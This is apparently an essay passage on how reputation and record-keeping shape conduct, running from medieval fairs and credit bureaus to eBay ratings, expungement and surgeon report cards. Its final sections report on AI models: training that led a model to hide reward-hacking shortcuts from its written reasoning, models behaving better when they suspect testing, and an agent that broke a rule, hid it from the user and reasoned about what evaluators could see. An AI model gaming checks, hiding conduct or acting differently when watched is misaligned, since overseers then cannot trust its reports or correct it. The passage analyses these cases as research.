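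The power to exclude could also serve other purposes. France took over Champagne in 1285 and later went to war with Flanders. In January 1297, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and confiscated their goods. Some of them could then no longer make payments they had promised and were banned from the fairs as defaulters. The record of default was accurate but omitted the crown's part in causing it. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, which Edwards and Ogilvie attribute mainly to the crown's treatment of foreign merchants.

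### Credit reports for sale

American wholesalers faced the merchants' old problem on a larger scale. They sold goods to country stores on six months' credit, and according to Financial History (2017) they relied largely on personal relationships to judge distant customers. Many of these customers failed to pay after the financial panic of 1837. Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant whose own business had failed in the panic, opened the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841 to sell information about such customers.

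Confidential correspondents around the country, many of them lawyers and bankers, supplied the agency's reports. They described a trader's character as well as his solvency, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency*. Clerks in New York copied the letters into ledgers, and anyone with a business interest could pay to consult them. By August 1841 the agency had 133 subscribers, and by 1861 it had offices in 18 American cities.

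Bunk's *Rate the Room*, a book excerpt on early credit rating, describes a free trial that Tappan offered. A merchant could bring in a list of his recent bad debts and see how the agency had rated those customers when he sold to them. This was a sensible way to check whether the agency's records could have helped him avoid those debts, but it could not show how many good customers the agency had wrongly marked down, since those customers would not be on his list.

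The agency later took the name R.G. Dun & Company, and a surviving collection of its ledgers fills 2,522 handwritten volumes. According to Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports*, entries cover a firm's age, its net worth and the sources of its wealth, and sometimes comment on the owners' reputations. At first, the agency sold something close to village gossip that locals wrote down for readers hundreds of miles away.

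But villagers usually know who is talking and can weigh a rival's story accordingly, whereas subscribers paid for reports without knowing who had written them. The trader described in a report generally could not read or answer it. An Ohio merchant named John Beardsley sued Tappan for libel over a report on him and won $10,000 from a jury, though the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1870.

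In the late 1850s, the agency and its rival Bradstreet began publishing books that reduced each firm to a coded rating. A wholesaler could compare a grocer in Georgia with one in Ohio in seconds, but could not tell from the code whether a low rating was due to drinking, a fire or a bad harvest. The two companies merged in 1933 to form Dun & Bradstreet.

Consumer credit bureaus applied the same idea to households, and later turned each file into a single score. Lenders now supply most of the entries, which makes local malice less likely but still allows many clerical errors. In a study in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress, about a quarter of 1,001 consumers found a possible error that could affect their score in at least one of their three reports. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. American consumers can dispute such errors,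 a right that the agency's early subjects lacked, and bureaus must delete most bad debts after some years.

Credit bureaus seem to improve repayment. Antonio Doblas-Madrid and Raoul Minetti studied American lenders that joined a business credit bureau at different times, and reported in 2013 that sharing information reduced late payments and defaults. The bureau's files matter because lenders, who decide whether to refuse credit, consult them first.

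### What a good name is worth on eBay

Online marketplaces went back to collecting reports from the traders themselves, and made those reports free for anyone to read. On eBay, buyers leave a positive, neutral or negative rating and a short comment, and the site displays the totals beside the seller's account name. Some rating registries for AI agents now copy this design.

Established sellers might get better prices because of their ratings, or because they write better descriptions and answer questions faster. To separate these explanations, Paul Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2006, with an experienced dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched lots of cards under his usual name and under newly created names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name.

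If that premium held for all his sales, a dealer who took one payment and sent nothing would have to make a little over 12 more sales of the same value before the premium he lost equalled what he had stolen. This rough calculation assumes that he could return as an ordinary newcomer and that eBay took no other action against him. The premium is also an estimate of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, since honest newcomers have to accept the lower price too.

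In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings, and buyers offered no less for cards sold under those names. Perhaps buyers already trusted newcomers so little that a bad rating made no difference, or they did not look closely at the ratings. Both experiments involved one dealer and cheap goods, so the premium could be quite different for a car.

Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu tracked eBay sellers over time and reported in 2010 that an established seller's first negative rating hurt sales much more than later ones did. Weekly sales grew by 5% on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. Later negative ratings also arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers may work hard to keep a spotless record and take less care once it is gone, which would explain both results. But a seller whose service was already getting worse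 would also collect complaints more quickly.

Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This looks like the end-game defection seen in laboratory experiments. Some sellers may instead have run out of money and failed to post goods they had meant to send. The ratings don't show which happened, because buyers would have the same complaint about a missing parcel in either case.

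### Inflated ratings and bought reviews

Most eBay ratings are so positive that they carry little information. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that sellers averaged 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller had 100%. Many unhappy buyers leave no rating. Until eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings in 2008, buyers also had reason to fear that a seller would answer a bad rating with another.

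Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden showed how ratings can lose their meaning over time. On an online labour market, the average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Employers' private feedback, which workers could not see, did not rise in the same way. This suggests that better work does not fully explain the increase. When the site began to publish averages of the private feedback, those scores started to rise too.

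Ratings work because they can hurt people, but this also leads many people to give dishonest ones. Filippas and colleagues think employers do not want to harm a worker whose living depends on the score. As averages rise, a four-star rating becomes more damaging, so a kind employer gives five, which raises the average again. A villager can tell a neighbour that the roofer is slow but honest and that his wife has been ill, whereas an employer who feels sorry for a worker can only give a higher rating.

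Sellers also write their own praise. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found that the review site Yelp had filtered out about 16% of its Boston restaurant reviews as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. A filter can miss fake reviews and remove real ones, so 16% is only an indication of how much fraud there was.

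Checking who may write a review helps keep out fake ones. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Compared with other hotels, those with a competitor nearby had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, which suggests that some rivals were writing them.

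Even a genuine purchase doesn't guarantee an honest review. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, gave it five stars and got their money back from the seller. Ratings and sales rose during the recruiting. After it stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor and the fake reviews had misled real customers. Amazon can delete such reviews and close sellers' accounts, but it often acts only after the sellers have profited.

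## Forgetting, expungement and second chances

American credit bureaus must drop most bad debts from a person's file after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, and many states let people clear old criminal records. These rules keep lenders and employers from seeing information they want. The case for them is that someone whose reputation is permanently ruined has little left to protect, and that an old record may no longer describe the person.

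The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows roughly how much a community can forgive. At δ = 0.8, a cheat gains 1 point and loses 4 on average if excluded permanently. Two rounds of exclusion would take away 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points, which is enough to deter cheating. If only half of all cheating is detected, deterrence takes four rounds. A longer penalty isn't needed to deter a self-interested player who can do this sum. And if nobody who knows that a roofer cheated will ever hire him again, he loses nothing by cheating the few customers who haven't heard.

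*Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) found signs of both effects in crime reports from 15 American states. Registration laws make convicted sex offenders give their details to the police, and notification laws make those details public. Some registries, such as Michigan's, were empty when they opened, while Massachusetts included older convictions and started with nearly 8,000 people. Publishing an empty registry can't affect registered offenders, so any fall in crime must come from people who fear being added.

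Sex offences fell when states introduced public notification, but they fell less where more offenders were registered. Prescott and Rockoff infer that publicity deterred people who were not on the registry and may have made those on it more likely to reoffend, because losing friends, work and housing makes a law-abiding life less attractive. They used crime totals rather than following individual offenders, so the second effect is less certain. Registration with the police, without public notification, was associated with fewer offences against neighbours and acquaintances.

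### Clearing criminal records

Expungement removes a conviction from public view. In Michigan, people with few convictions could apply after at least five years, and a judge decided whether to grant it. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5% of those eligible obtained it within five years of qualifying. Within a year, recipients' wages were over 22% higher than their earlier trend predicted, mostly because people without work found jobs and people with very little work found more. Only about 4% of recipients were convicted of any crime in the five years after expungement.

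*Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) examines records that drop out of background checks automatically, without an application or a judge's approval. Under federal law, background-check companies can't report a charge that ended without a conviction once it is seven years old, at least for jobs paying under $75,000. Maryland applies the same limit to convictions when the job is low-paid. Agan and colleagues linked court records from three states and a Texas county to tax data, and found no rise in employment when the seven years were up.

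They also studied Pennsylvania, which began sealing records automatically in 2019. People whose only charges had ended without conviction did no better after sealing than similar people whose unpaid court fines had delayed sealing. This comparison is weaker evidence than the seven-year results because the pandemic began in the middle of it.

Their explanation is that a record does its damage early. In their survey, half of hiring professionals said they would reject a qualified applicant charged with a minor drug offence the year before, even without a conviction. Between 15% and 25% would do so if the charge was seven years old and had not led to conviction. But by then the applicant may have gaps in their work history and a series of temporary jobs, which clearing the record does not remove. Work through online platforms, such as driving for a ride-hailing app, fits this account. The platforms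 check records but mostly ignore work history, and the share of people working through them more than doubled after the seven-year mark, though only from about 0.3%.

Both sets of findings can be right, because people tend to apply for expungement when they are ready to look for work. San Joaquin County, California, reduced old felonies to misdemeanours in a nearly random order, mostly without being asked. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) studied these reductions and found employment gains among people who had probably requested one, but none among the larger group who had not. Telling some of the larger group about their reduction made no difference. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, on the same research, reports that the gains for those who asked were similar to those in earlier studies, but that the results rule out gains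 that large for everyone.

It is unclear how much of the applicants' gain came from the cleared record. Some would have found work without it, while others may have needed both the motivation and the clean record.

Criminal records also become less predictive with age. In the Texas data, a recent charge strongly predicted another one, but six years after their last charge or conviction, people were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population. An employer who rejects an applicant over a ten-year-old theft is probably learning very little about the risk of hiring them.

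### Who pays when lenders forget

An old bankruptcy is still informative to lenders. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed Americans whose bankruptcies dropped off their credit reports after ten years. The law sets the removal date, so a sudden change in their credit at that point is unlikely to come from a new job or better health. For the former bankrupts with the best credit scores, the removal lifted their scores past those of 19% of the general population and raised their credit-card limits by about $1,800.

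The improvement in scores disappeared within about a year, and scores then fell below what the old scores had predicted. Former bankrupts also ended up with more debt and more late payments than their old scores implied. Musto concludes that lenders had given them too much credit. The comparison group had never been bankrupt, so part of the gap could reflect differences that the old scores missed.

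*Bad Credit, No Problem?*, a later study of the same rule, also found large increases in credit, but no effect on employment or earnings. Bankruptcies that had dropped off the reports still predicted trouble with credit, but not how people fared at work. Removing them therefore hurts lenders but not employers, and lenders may pass the cost on to other borrowers.

Suppose a lender has 100 customers. Eighty have never defaulted and each have a 5% chance of defaulting. The other twenty have defaulted before and each have a 20% chance. If the lender can no longer tell them apart, everyone looks like an 8% risk, so loan terms improve for the twenty and worsen for the eighty.

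In 2012 a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman estimated how the deletion changed the risk lenders would assign to each borrower. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

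Those harmed were mainly poorer borrowers who had never defaulted. Many had short credit histories, so their lack of defaults had been the main evidence in their favour. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman warns that restricting information often hurts the kind of people it is supposed to help.

American results are milder. When credit bureaus removed some court and tax records in 2017, people whose records were removed got card limits about 6% higher and took on more card debt. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that credit for people without such records shifted away from groups in which the records had been common, with no significant change in the total. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing bankruptcy records benefits former bankrupts substantially but causes a modest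 loss overall. The American bankruptcy rule removes ten-year-old records a few at a time, while Chile deleted recent defaults for millions of people at once, which probably explains much of the difference.

### The right to be forgotten

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still brought them up. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove results for their name that are inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public interest in them is stronger. The newspaper's page stayed online. In terms of the earlier models, the ruling lowers q, the chance that the next person knows the record, without destroying the record or giving anyone a new name.

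Over the first five years, people asked Google to remove 3.2 million web addresses, and Google agreed to a little under half. The total requested has since passed five million. Theo Bertram and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in 2019 that 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation-management companies, made 16% of the requests. As with expungement in Michigan, when people must apply for a right, those with the knowledge or money to do so benefit disproportionately.

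### Short memories and forgiveness

Forgetting may also help people who keep dealing with one another. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Each round, a computer paired the students anonymously and at random within groups of eight. Players knew their partners only from a screen showing what the two of them had done in their last zero, one, two, three or four rounds together.

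When players saw no past rounds, cooperation sank to about 10%. In the second half of the experiment, it was highest, at around 60%, among players who saw two past rounds. This was significantly higher than among those who saw none or four, but the experiment doesn't establish that two is better than one or three.

Ma and colleagues fitted a model in which a longer history has two opposite effects. It steadies a partnership that is going well. A typical player who sees only cooperation cooperates again 70% of the time after seeing one round, 91% after two and 99% after four. But a past defection has more influence than past cooperation, and a longer history keeps it visible for longer. If the partner cooperated in half the rounds shown, the player cooperates about 80% of the time after seeing two rounds and 76% after four. Pairs who had fallen into mutual defection also recovered most easily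 when they could see only one round.

Theorists disagree about whether short memories generally help cooperation. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, by Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, describes a model in which they do. A more recent study, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society*, found more cooperation when strategies use a longer history, particularly if they depend on how events unfolded and not just on the number of good and bad moves. Ma's students mostly responded to how often a partner had cooperated, so a long memory may have hurt them because of how they used it.

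Forgiveness matters most when some defections are mistakes. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. Over a long game they average 1.5 points a round instead of the 2 they would get by always cooperating, however rare the mistakes are.

Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by ignoring a defection with probability g. Too much generosity invites cheating, and the donation game shows where the limit lies. A refusal saves c now and loses b in the next round with probability δ(1 − g), so refusing doesn't pay if

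δ(1 − g)b ≥ c, or g ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, players can forgive up to 37.5% of refusals. At that rate, one accidental refusal leads to 1.7 more on average before the pair recovers. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reported in 2012 that people do something similar in games where a computer sometimes reverses their choices. Many didn't retaliate after a first defection, and many who did later went back to cooperating.

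### What forgetting would mean for an AI agent

In the standing models, a bad player regains a good reputation by helping others, whereas an identity reset restores the reputation without changing the conduct. The firm or the developer has four ways to clear the record of the sales-channel agent that posted a wrong revenue figure.

| Action | Second chance or escape? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete its external memory | Neither, unless the notes caused the mistake or were the only record of it | Users, in privacy; the deployer, if the notes were evidence |
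| Give it a new identifier | Escape | Whoever runs the agent |
| Retrain the model | Second chance, if tests show that the fault is gone | Later customers and the developer |
| Retire the version | Neither for the version; an escape for the developer if the successor has the same fault | Customers, if the successor is better; otherwise the developer |

Deleting a language model's notes doesn't change its weights, and colleagues still remember the mistake. It may even make the model more likely to repeat the mistake, because it also removes any correction someone saved after the first error. But if a false note caused the error, deleting that note is like correcting a mistake on a credit report.

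Giving an agent a new identifier hides its record from the next client without changing how the agent works. Clients then have reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones, as they do wherever pseudonyms are easy to replace. A firm may have a good reason to replace an identifier, such as stolen credentials, but it can link the new one to the old so that the history carries over.

Retraining comes closest to reform, although the developer does the work rather than the model. Applicants in Michigan could show a judge years of ordinary life. A retrained model has no such history, but its developer can test it on thousands of similar requests in a day, which provides good evidence if the tests resemble the job. A good record from before retraining becomes less reliable, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

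Retiring a model version protects customers only if people stop using it, which a developer can't guarantee once it has published the weights. The successor usually keeps the product's name and may have been trained on much of the same data with similar methods. If it makes the same kind of mistake, filing the old complaints under a version nobody runs any more mainly helps the developer.

Fixed time limits on records suit people better than they suit models. People grow older and their circumstances change, which is part of why a six-year-old conviction predicts so little. A model version's weights don't change with age, so a fault found two years ago is still informative if the same version runs with the same instructions and tools. A new version can immediately make the record of that fault out of date. A record of an agent's failures should therefore expire when someone shows that the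 cause is gone, and until then it should stay attached to the developer and deployer.

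## Evidence that reputation rewards looking good

A record contains only what somebody noticed, however long people keep it. The roofer's customers can see his slates from the street, but few of them will climb into the loft to check the felt underneath. Suppose doing either job properly costs him c = 1 and brings in b = 3 of later business if the next customer knows about it. If nine in ten customers notice the slates and one in ten notices the felt, good slates bring in 2.7 on average and good felt brings in 0.3, so he does better to lay the slates properly and skimp on the felt. He could then have an excellent reputation in the village even though his roofs will leak in five years.

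Rewards for visible work can also draw effort away from work that is harder to see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only one of a worker's tasks, paying more for that task may lead the worker to neglect the others. The sellers who bought five-star reviews faked their records, but a reputation can mislead even when every entry in it is true.

### Giving with and without a score

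In most image-scoring experiments, a donor who helps a generous recipient also improves his own record, so researchers can't tell whether he is rewarding generosity or trying to look generous. Engelmann and Fischbacher designed an experiment to separate these motives in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009). In groups of 16, 80 students in Zurich played 80 rounds in which a donor could give up 6 points so that a recipient got 15. Each student had a public score for half of the session and a private one for the other half, and knew this from the start. When a student's score was public, later donors could see how often the student had helped in their last five turns as donor. No other player could see a private score.

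| | Helped recipients with a public score | Helped recipients with a private score |
|---|---|---|
| Donors with a public score | 74% | 69% |
| Donors with a private score | 37% | 32% |

People helped roughly twice as often when their score was public. Twenty of the 80 students never helped while their score was private but helped several times while it was public. The 32% in the bottom right cell is the best evidence for other motives, because those donors could neither build a reputation nor reward a recipient's record. Engelmann and Fischbacher acknowledge that some of them may have wanted to impress the experimenters, who could see every choice.

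Many students also seemed to know how good they needed to look. The most common public score was four out of five, while the most common private score was zero. Students with a public score of four earned the most, averaging 2.42 points a round compared with 1.92 for those with a perfect record. Students with public scores helped more often when they were below four and less often when they were above it.

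Students who helped at least twice as often when they were being scored, and who paid little attention to recipients' records, earned 1.23 times their group's average. Students who rewarded good records, and whose own giving depended little on being scored, earned 0.69 times the average. If successful strategies spread, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, the first group's strategy would replace the second's, and nobody would be left to reward a good score.

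### Looking fair to oneself

People also try to look fair to themselves when no one else is watching. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, reports experiments in which each participant chose between an attractive task and a dull one, and a stranger got the other. In the first study, 16 of 20 people took the attractive task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In the second, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 people flipped it, and nine of those ten took the attractive task. Fair flips would favour at least nine of ten people only about 1% of the time, so some of them probably ignored the result or found a reason to flip again.

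These samples are tiny, but the result held up in later experiments. People who flipped the coin and then took the better task rated their choice as more moral than people who simply took it. *Moral hypocrisy*, by Batson, Thompson and Chen, tested whether people who won the flip honestly could account for those ratings and found no support for that explanation. Earlier studies in *Moral Hypocrisy*, by Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), suggest that people manage this largely by not comparing what they did with their own standards.

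Batson's group concluded that people want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. A more charitable interpretation is that they flip the coin hoping to win honestly and look for an excuse only when they lose. If they need an excuse, they presumably care somewhat about fairness, but the stranger got the dull task under either interpretation.

People can also avoid thinking badly of themselves by not finding out what their choices do to others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) tested this, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the design. A player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When players could see these amounts, 74% chose the even split. In another version, the stranger's two payments had a 50% chance of being swapped, in which case taking $6 would do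 no harm. Players could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these players, 44% didn't click, and 86% of that group took the $6. Among players who clicked and learned that taking $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25% took it.

The study was small, but *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found much the same. About 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice affected someone else, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it.

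It is less clear why people choose not to know. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original study, confirmed the effect in a double-blind experiment, so fear of the experimenter's opinion can't be the whole cause. Spiekermann suggests that some people sincerely think generosity is a duty only when the facts are certain. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that the original study did not separate worry about one's image, beliefs about what the norm requires, and expected guilt. Reputation can still make ignorance more valuable, because people generally blame someone less for harm he didn't know about, and a roofer who never looks at the felt can truthfully say he didn't know its condition.

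An experiment that Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner ran with 701 readers of a German newspaper gives more direct evidence that people care what others think. Each player had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share with a stranger. Among players with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 if the stranger would never learn how much they had started with, compared with 2.6% if the stranger would. A gift of €500 looks like an even split of €1,000. The difference is statistically significant, but even when the stranger would never find out, more than nine in ten players with €3,000 gave some other amount.

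### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

A record can do more harm when professionals choose whom to serve. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look worse than they were.

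Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using records of elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill by this measure, relative to the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. Hospitals can't easily turn away heart attack patients, because they need emergency care, but a surgeon can usually decline to perform a bypass, so the surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients.

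In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons admitted that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said they had more trouble finding a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Whether the report cards worked depends on which patients are counted. Among people who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies in New York had found similar improvements and credited them to better care. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, with or without surgery, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group, and another did not. The published death rate had improved partly because it no longer included the people most likely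 to die. Healthier patients had more bypasses and gained a little from them.

Adjusting for risk did not prevent this, for reasons that would apply to many ratings. Surgeons know things about their patients that are not in the database. A mediocre surgeon can also get results similar to a good surgeon's by operating on easy cases, where skill makes less difference. And if a surgeon does 100 bypasses a year and loses three patients, one more death raises the rate by a third, so a cautious surgeon may turn down a hard case even if the adjustment is fair on average.

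The report cards did help some patients find suitable hospitals, since the most seriously ill increasingly went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues warn that they studied only the first few years, and that better surgeons might gain business in the long run. Keeping the grades private would reduce the temptation to select patients, but Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) cites research suggesting that quality improves only when the grades are public.

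### Partners who look for motives

All of this assumes that observers judge people by a few visible acts. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank argued that people mostly choose partners by trying to work out what they are like, and that this changes which behaviour benefits them. Suppose the roofer would usually gain £100 by cheating on a job, but on one job in ten he could gain £5,000. Keeping a customer's goodwill is worth £2,000 to him. A roofer who calculates each time will cheat only on the £5,000 jobs. A customer who can tell that he calculates will either not hire him or pay someone to inspect all his work. A roofer who never considers what he could get away with gives up an average of £590 a job, well below the £2,000 that a customer's goodwill is worth. He loses money by being honest on the occasional big job but does better over his career.

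Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak formalised this argument in 2015. It is hard to keep up a pretence of not calculating for years while others watch for slips, and the pretender still has to forgo the £5,000 whenever there is any chance of discovery. Actually caring about customers takes no such effort. On this view, concern for reputation and real concern for others are compatible, since the first can explain why people have the second.

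Experiments support parts of the argument. Jillian Jordan and colleagues reported in 2016 that people were more likely to help without first checking the cost when others could see whether they had checked. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers with more money, and the helpers did return more of it. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found in 1993 that after half an hour's conversation, strangers could predict better than chance who would defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In Zurich, by contrast, donors saw only a number between zero and five. They could not ask whether a score of four reflected kindness or calculation, so the setting was about as favourable as possible to people managing their image.

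Good conduct may also become a habit. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated games in which cooperating either was or wasn't in their interest, and then one-off games with strangers. Those who had become used to cooperating were more generous in the one-off games. The habit had to last only minutes, so the experiment doesn't tell us whether a roofer who had worked carefully for twenty years would do the same for their last customer.

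These explanations make different predictions about what people do when no one is watching. The Zurich design would allow one test, because half of the students had a public score before a private one. If scoring builds habits, those students should help more under the private score than students who began with it. A second test is to measure something that people don't know anyone is checking. If an unannounced inspection finds that the roofer's felt has improved along with the street-side slates, reputation has made him more careful, but if only the slates have improved, he has learned where people look. The surgeons did badly on a version of this test, though their patients' families had only a published rate to judge them by.

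### Penalties on a model's written reasoning

Training similarly pushes language models to look good to observers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) explains that during training, another language model judges how bad the model's conduct was, and the developer lowers the reward to match. Misbehaviour that the judge can't detect therefore earns the same reward as good behaviour.

Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an example from Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, like altering the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. In one training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but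 took more of them without mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This resembles the surgeons' report cards quite closely. In both cases, rewarding a measure that had been a fair guide to conduct made it a worse guide. But the surgeons turned patients away because they knew a death would hurt their grade, whereas training can have its effect without any foresight from the model. The training algorithm makes the penalised text less likely, and if dropping the mention of the shortcut is easier than dropping the shortcut itself, the model stops mentioning it before it stops using it. The result doesn't show that the model wanted to hide anything or had any view of how it looked. It is closer to Nowak and Sigmund's simulations,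 where selection favours whatever scores well, than to Batson's students with their coin.

Reward may also explain only a small part of how a model behaves. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers report in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from predicting text and then imitating example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised them, and they caution that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. If it does hold, much of a model's good conduct is more like a habit learned from others than an attempt to look good to a grader.

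### Conduct under suspected testing

A model resembles a person managing their image more closely when it behaves better because it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being tested. The models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they did not. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in a simulated office much more often when it had written that the situation was real. This is weaker evidence, because whatever made a scenario seem real might also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

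Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers awareness of being evaluated together with deliberate underperformance. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident with newer Claude models, the models behaved better but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved. A model may also consider, unprompted, what evaluators can see. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post about an earlier Google model, describes an agent that recognised a rule, broke it, hid this from the user and reasoned about what evaluators could observe. This was a single set-up, but nobody designed it to provoke the model.

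A person who behaves well for an inspector usually expects to gain from a good report. An instance of a model will no longer be running when the report comes out, and the developer gains instead, because it can release and sell the model. A model that behaves well on tests may simply have learned in training that test-like text goes with careful answers. Either way, good test results are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Evaluators can measure the gap between tested and ordinary behavior by giving a model matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests, and by comparing the results with records of real use.

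Frank's argument might apply to models too, if people could see how a model reaches its decisions. Jordan's participants trusted helpers more when they could see that the helpers had not checked what helping would cost. A model's written reasoning gives developers a similar, though partial, view of how it decides. That view is useful only while training does not target the reasoning, so developers who want to keep it have to correct the model's conduct without penalising reasoning they dislike.

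## Borrowed accountability in training text

If models get most of their good conduct from predicting and imitating text, as Gemini seems to, that conduct depends partly on how careful the text's authors were. Many had good reason to be careful. A surveyor who certifies a leaking roof as sound may face a lawsuit, and a journalist who invents a quotation may never work for a newspaper again.

Borrowed accountability is the care that a model's output inherits from authors who risked their own names when they wrote the training text. The argument for it has four steps:

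1. Many authors of published text could lose a job, a lawsuit or their standing over a false or cruel statement.
2. They therefore checked facts, named sources, hedged doubtful claims and cut insults, which shaped the text.
3. A model trained to predict this text learns to produce the same forms of caution.
4. The model faces none of the authors' risks when it does so.

### What authors put at risk

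Scholars deliberately risk having their mistakes exposed. The blog Inframethodology (2026) argues that academic publication exists mainly to expose results to criticism from qualified peers, since good ideas would circulate anyway. A paper therefore has to include details that critics can check, such as the sample size or the page number of a quotation. Because these details make mistakes easier to catch, authors have a reason to look for mistakes before they publish.

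Readers also treat authorship as evidence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), argues that a view is more likely to be worth thinking about if an expert human wrote it than if a language model did. One likely reason is that an expert who wastes colleagues' time soon loses their attention.

It is much harder to tell how much of the care in published text comes from fear of the consequences. A historian may check a date because an editor asked, or because she would hate to get it wrong even if nobody noticed. Like New York's heart surgeons, authors may also take the most care over what others can see. A model trained on their work could inherit that unevenness.

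### What it takes to assert something

An actor who shouts on stage that the theatre is on fire has not asserted that it is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, sorts theories of assertion into four groups, which define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. On a commitment theory, a roofer who tells a customer that her slates are new commits himself to defending the statement if she challenges it and withdrawing it if she proves him wrong.

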